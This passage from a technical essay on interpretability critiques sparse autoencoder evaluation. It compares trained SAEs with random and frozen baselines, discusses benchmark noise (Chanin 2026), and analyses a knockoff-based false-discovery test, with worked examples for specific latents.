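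On the editing test, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 at layer 16 of Llama. One Llama baseline had collapsed, with zero explained variance and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.485. The test barely worked for any SAE at these layers, so similar scores there are no evidence that random parts are as good as learned ones.

### What the baselines can still learn

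Automated interpretability and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire and how strongly, so an encoder trained with a frozen decoder can still learn what they measure. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant control for these metrics, and the SAE with a frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The interpretability score can distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, at least in this comparison.

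The soft-frozen decoder is not a purely random baseline either. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature's direction lying within a cosine of 0.8 of *any* of the 73,728 random starts is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must be combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". But 0.8 is a loose limit. If s is a column's starting direction and f is a feature's direction perpendicular to it, the column can turn to

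d = 0.8s + 0.6f

This vector has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with s, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine with f is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The best of 73,728 random starts would have a cosine of about 0.09 with f, and a column that started there could reach 0.67.

One such column is a poor stand-in for f. If it is the only one that fires, the best reconstruction leaves 64% of the squared error. But suppose n latents turn towards f from starting directions that are perpendicular to one another and to f. If they all fire at the best strength, the remaining error is

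0.64 / (0.36n + 0.64)

For ten latents this is 15%, because their components along f add up while their random components point in different directions and partly cancel. A soft-frozen SAE could therefore learn a feature using several latents that fire in the right places and point partly along its direction.

The stricter versions in the table support this interpretation, because small turns in thousands of columns evidently make a large difference. At a limit of 0.95, a column can turn by at most about 18°, so its cosine with a direction perpendicular to its starting one can't exceed 0.31. Yet letting columns turn this far, instead of keeping them fixed, raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68.

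This objection limits what the result shows about SAEs, but neither the editing score nor the interpretability score can still certify that a latent's decoder column has the right direction. A soft-frozen column has almost no chance of pointing exactly along a feature's direction, yet SAEs with these columns did as well as fully trained ones at editing and nearly as well on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

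### Averages and single latents

An average over a whole SAE can also hide good latents. Suppose 1,000 of the 73,728 latents match features and have a perfect interpretability score, while the other latents, and every latent in a baseline, score 0.88. The trained SAE's average would be only 0.0016 higher than the baseline's. Korznikov and colleagues scored a random sample of 200 latents from each SAE, and the trained SAE's sample would include about three of the 1,000.

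Noise between runs would hide a difference that small. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran standard tests five times on the same SAE and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability, ten times the difference in the example, and 0.035 for single-latent probing, more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues' probing scores are averages over three trained SAEs, so the threshold doesn't apply to them directly, but someone who ran the test once on each SAE could easily miss a real difference of that size.

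Chanin also tested some of the scores on artificial data with known directions, using 35 trained SAEs. SAEs that recovered the directions better tended to score higher on single-latent probing, with a rank correlation of 0.70. When probes could use 16 latents, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing scores can therefore give some information about recovery but still fail to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

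Two other tests did worse. One measures whether ablating latents affects only the intended concept, and the other whether it removes an unwanted association from a probe. In Chanin's experiments, scores on both could fall as an SAE trained for longer, and a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on the second. He recommends abandoning both. Both kinds of test were part of the evidence on reweighted Matryoshka SAEs, and their unreliability may explain why their best scores came at different weights. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing in this way, because artificial activations come with no text or language model.

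Other researchers found a clearer difference by scoring latents one at a time. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, compared an SAE's latents with random directions. For each attribute of a trial, it selected the best latent or direction on half of the trials and measured its F1 on the other half. The random directions had an F1 of 0.22, and the SAE's latents scored 0.18 higher (uncertainty range 0.14 to 0.22). But when a probe could use all the latents or all the random directions to predict whether a trial would be completed, the SAE's advantage was only 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Many imperfect directions can together predict an outcome about as well as a set that contains good individual detectors.

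### Knockoffs and the meaning of "real"

Choosing the best of many latents can also produce false matches. If someone tests 32,768 latents for a link with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,600 will pass even if none has a real link. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addressed this with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries.

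The method creates an artificial copy of each latent's activations, called a knockoff. The copies should have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals have, but the method constructs them without looking at the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from originals and copies together. If βⱼ is the weight that it gives to latent j and β̃ⱼ the weight of the copy, the test statistic is

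Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If latent j adds no information about the label beyond the other latents, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with a strongly negative W therefore estimates how many of those with a strongly positive W got there by chance. For a target false discovery rate q, the method finds the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

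and selects every latent with a W of at least t.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, using 4,096 film reviews labeled as positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and set q to 10%. The method selected 129 of them at a threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 of the 512 had a W of −0.158 or lower.

He concludes that about a quarter of the latents are genuine for this task and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations, but the second claim doesn't follow. The method limits false discoveries but doesn't limit missed ones, and if two latents carry similar information, the classifier may use only one of them. A latent that perfectly detected Arabic script would also fail, because it has nothing to do with the sentiment of English film reviews. In this test, a "real" latent is one that is associated with a particular label, given the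 other latents.

The guarantee is also only approximate here. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution, in which exact zeros almost never occur, while SAE activations are often exactly zero. Latent 26371, which the method selected, is active on only 5% of inputs. A Gaussian copy would look quite different, but the method assumes that swapping a latent with its copy makes no statistical difference. Even with perfect copies, the 10% is an expected rate over many repetitions, so the error rate among these 129 could be higher.

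A latent can pass this test without matching a sentiment feature. Latent 8905 had the highest W, but it is active on 74% of inputs. If half of the reviews are positive, its precision for "positive" can't exceed 67%, and the same limit applies to "negative". How strongly it fires may still be informative. The test also doesn't measure whether Pythia uses the latent, and Enkhbayar notes that an association need not be causal. A latent for the token "terrible" could pass easily even in an untrained model, because the word predicts a bad review whether or not the model has learned anything.

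### Which criteria the null results weaken

These results mainly weaken the case for using a high average score in place of the seven criteria. They affect the criteria themselves less, but they show that some need baselines.

Precision and recall are still good evidence of when a latent fires. But if the feature is the presence of a particular token, they are not evidence of learning, since latents in an untrained model could score well on both. Tests on new data are useful because a latent that fires on the token "Christian" would fail them as a detector of Christianity.

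The decoder criterion also still holds, but a moderate cosine similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. Latent 6510's decoder column has a cosine of about 0.6 with the probe for S, and a soft-frozen column could reach that too. Latent 1085's cosine of 0.12 is only a little above the 0.09 expected from the best of tens of thousands of random directions. For "short", the convincing evidence came from the two ablations of latent 1085.

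None of the null tests reproduced a result like that. An untrained model can't spell, so ablating a latent can't damage its spelling, and the editing test used a trained mask over many latents instead of ablating one. The null results do weaken claims that infer a match between a particular latent and a feature from successful edits through a whole SAE. They also give a reason to require, for a match, that no other latent carries the feature, since a soft-frozen SAE could spread one feature over ten latents and still score well.

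For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Researchers could make a similar comparison for a single latent by searching a baseline for its best detector of the same feature. Latent 6510's F1 of 0.81 for detecting S words would be weak evidence that training had found the feature if the best latent in a frozen-encoder SAE scored 0.75, but strong evidence if that latent scored only 0.3.
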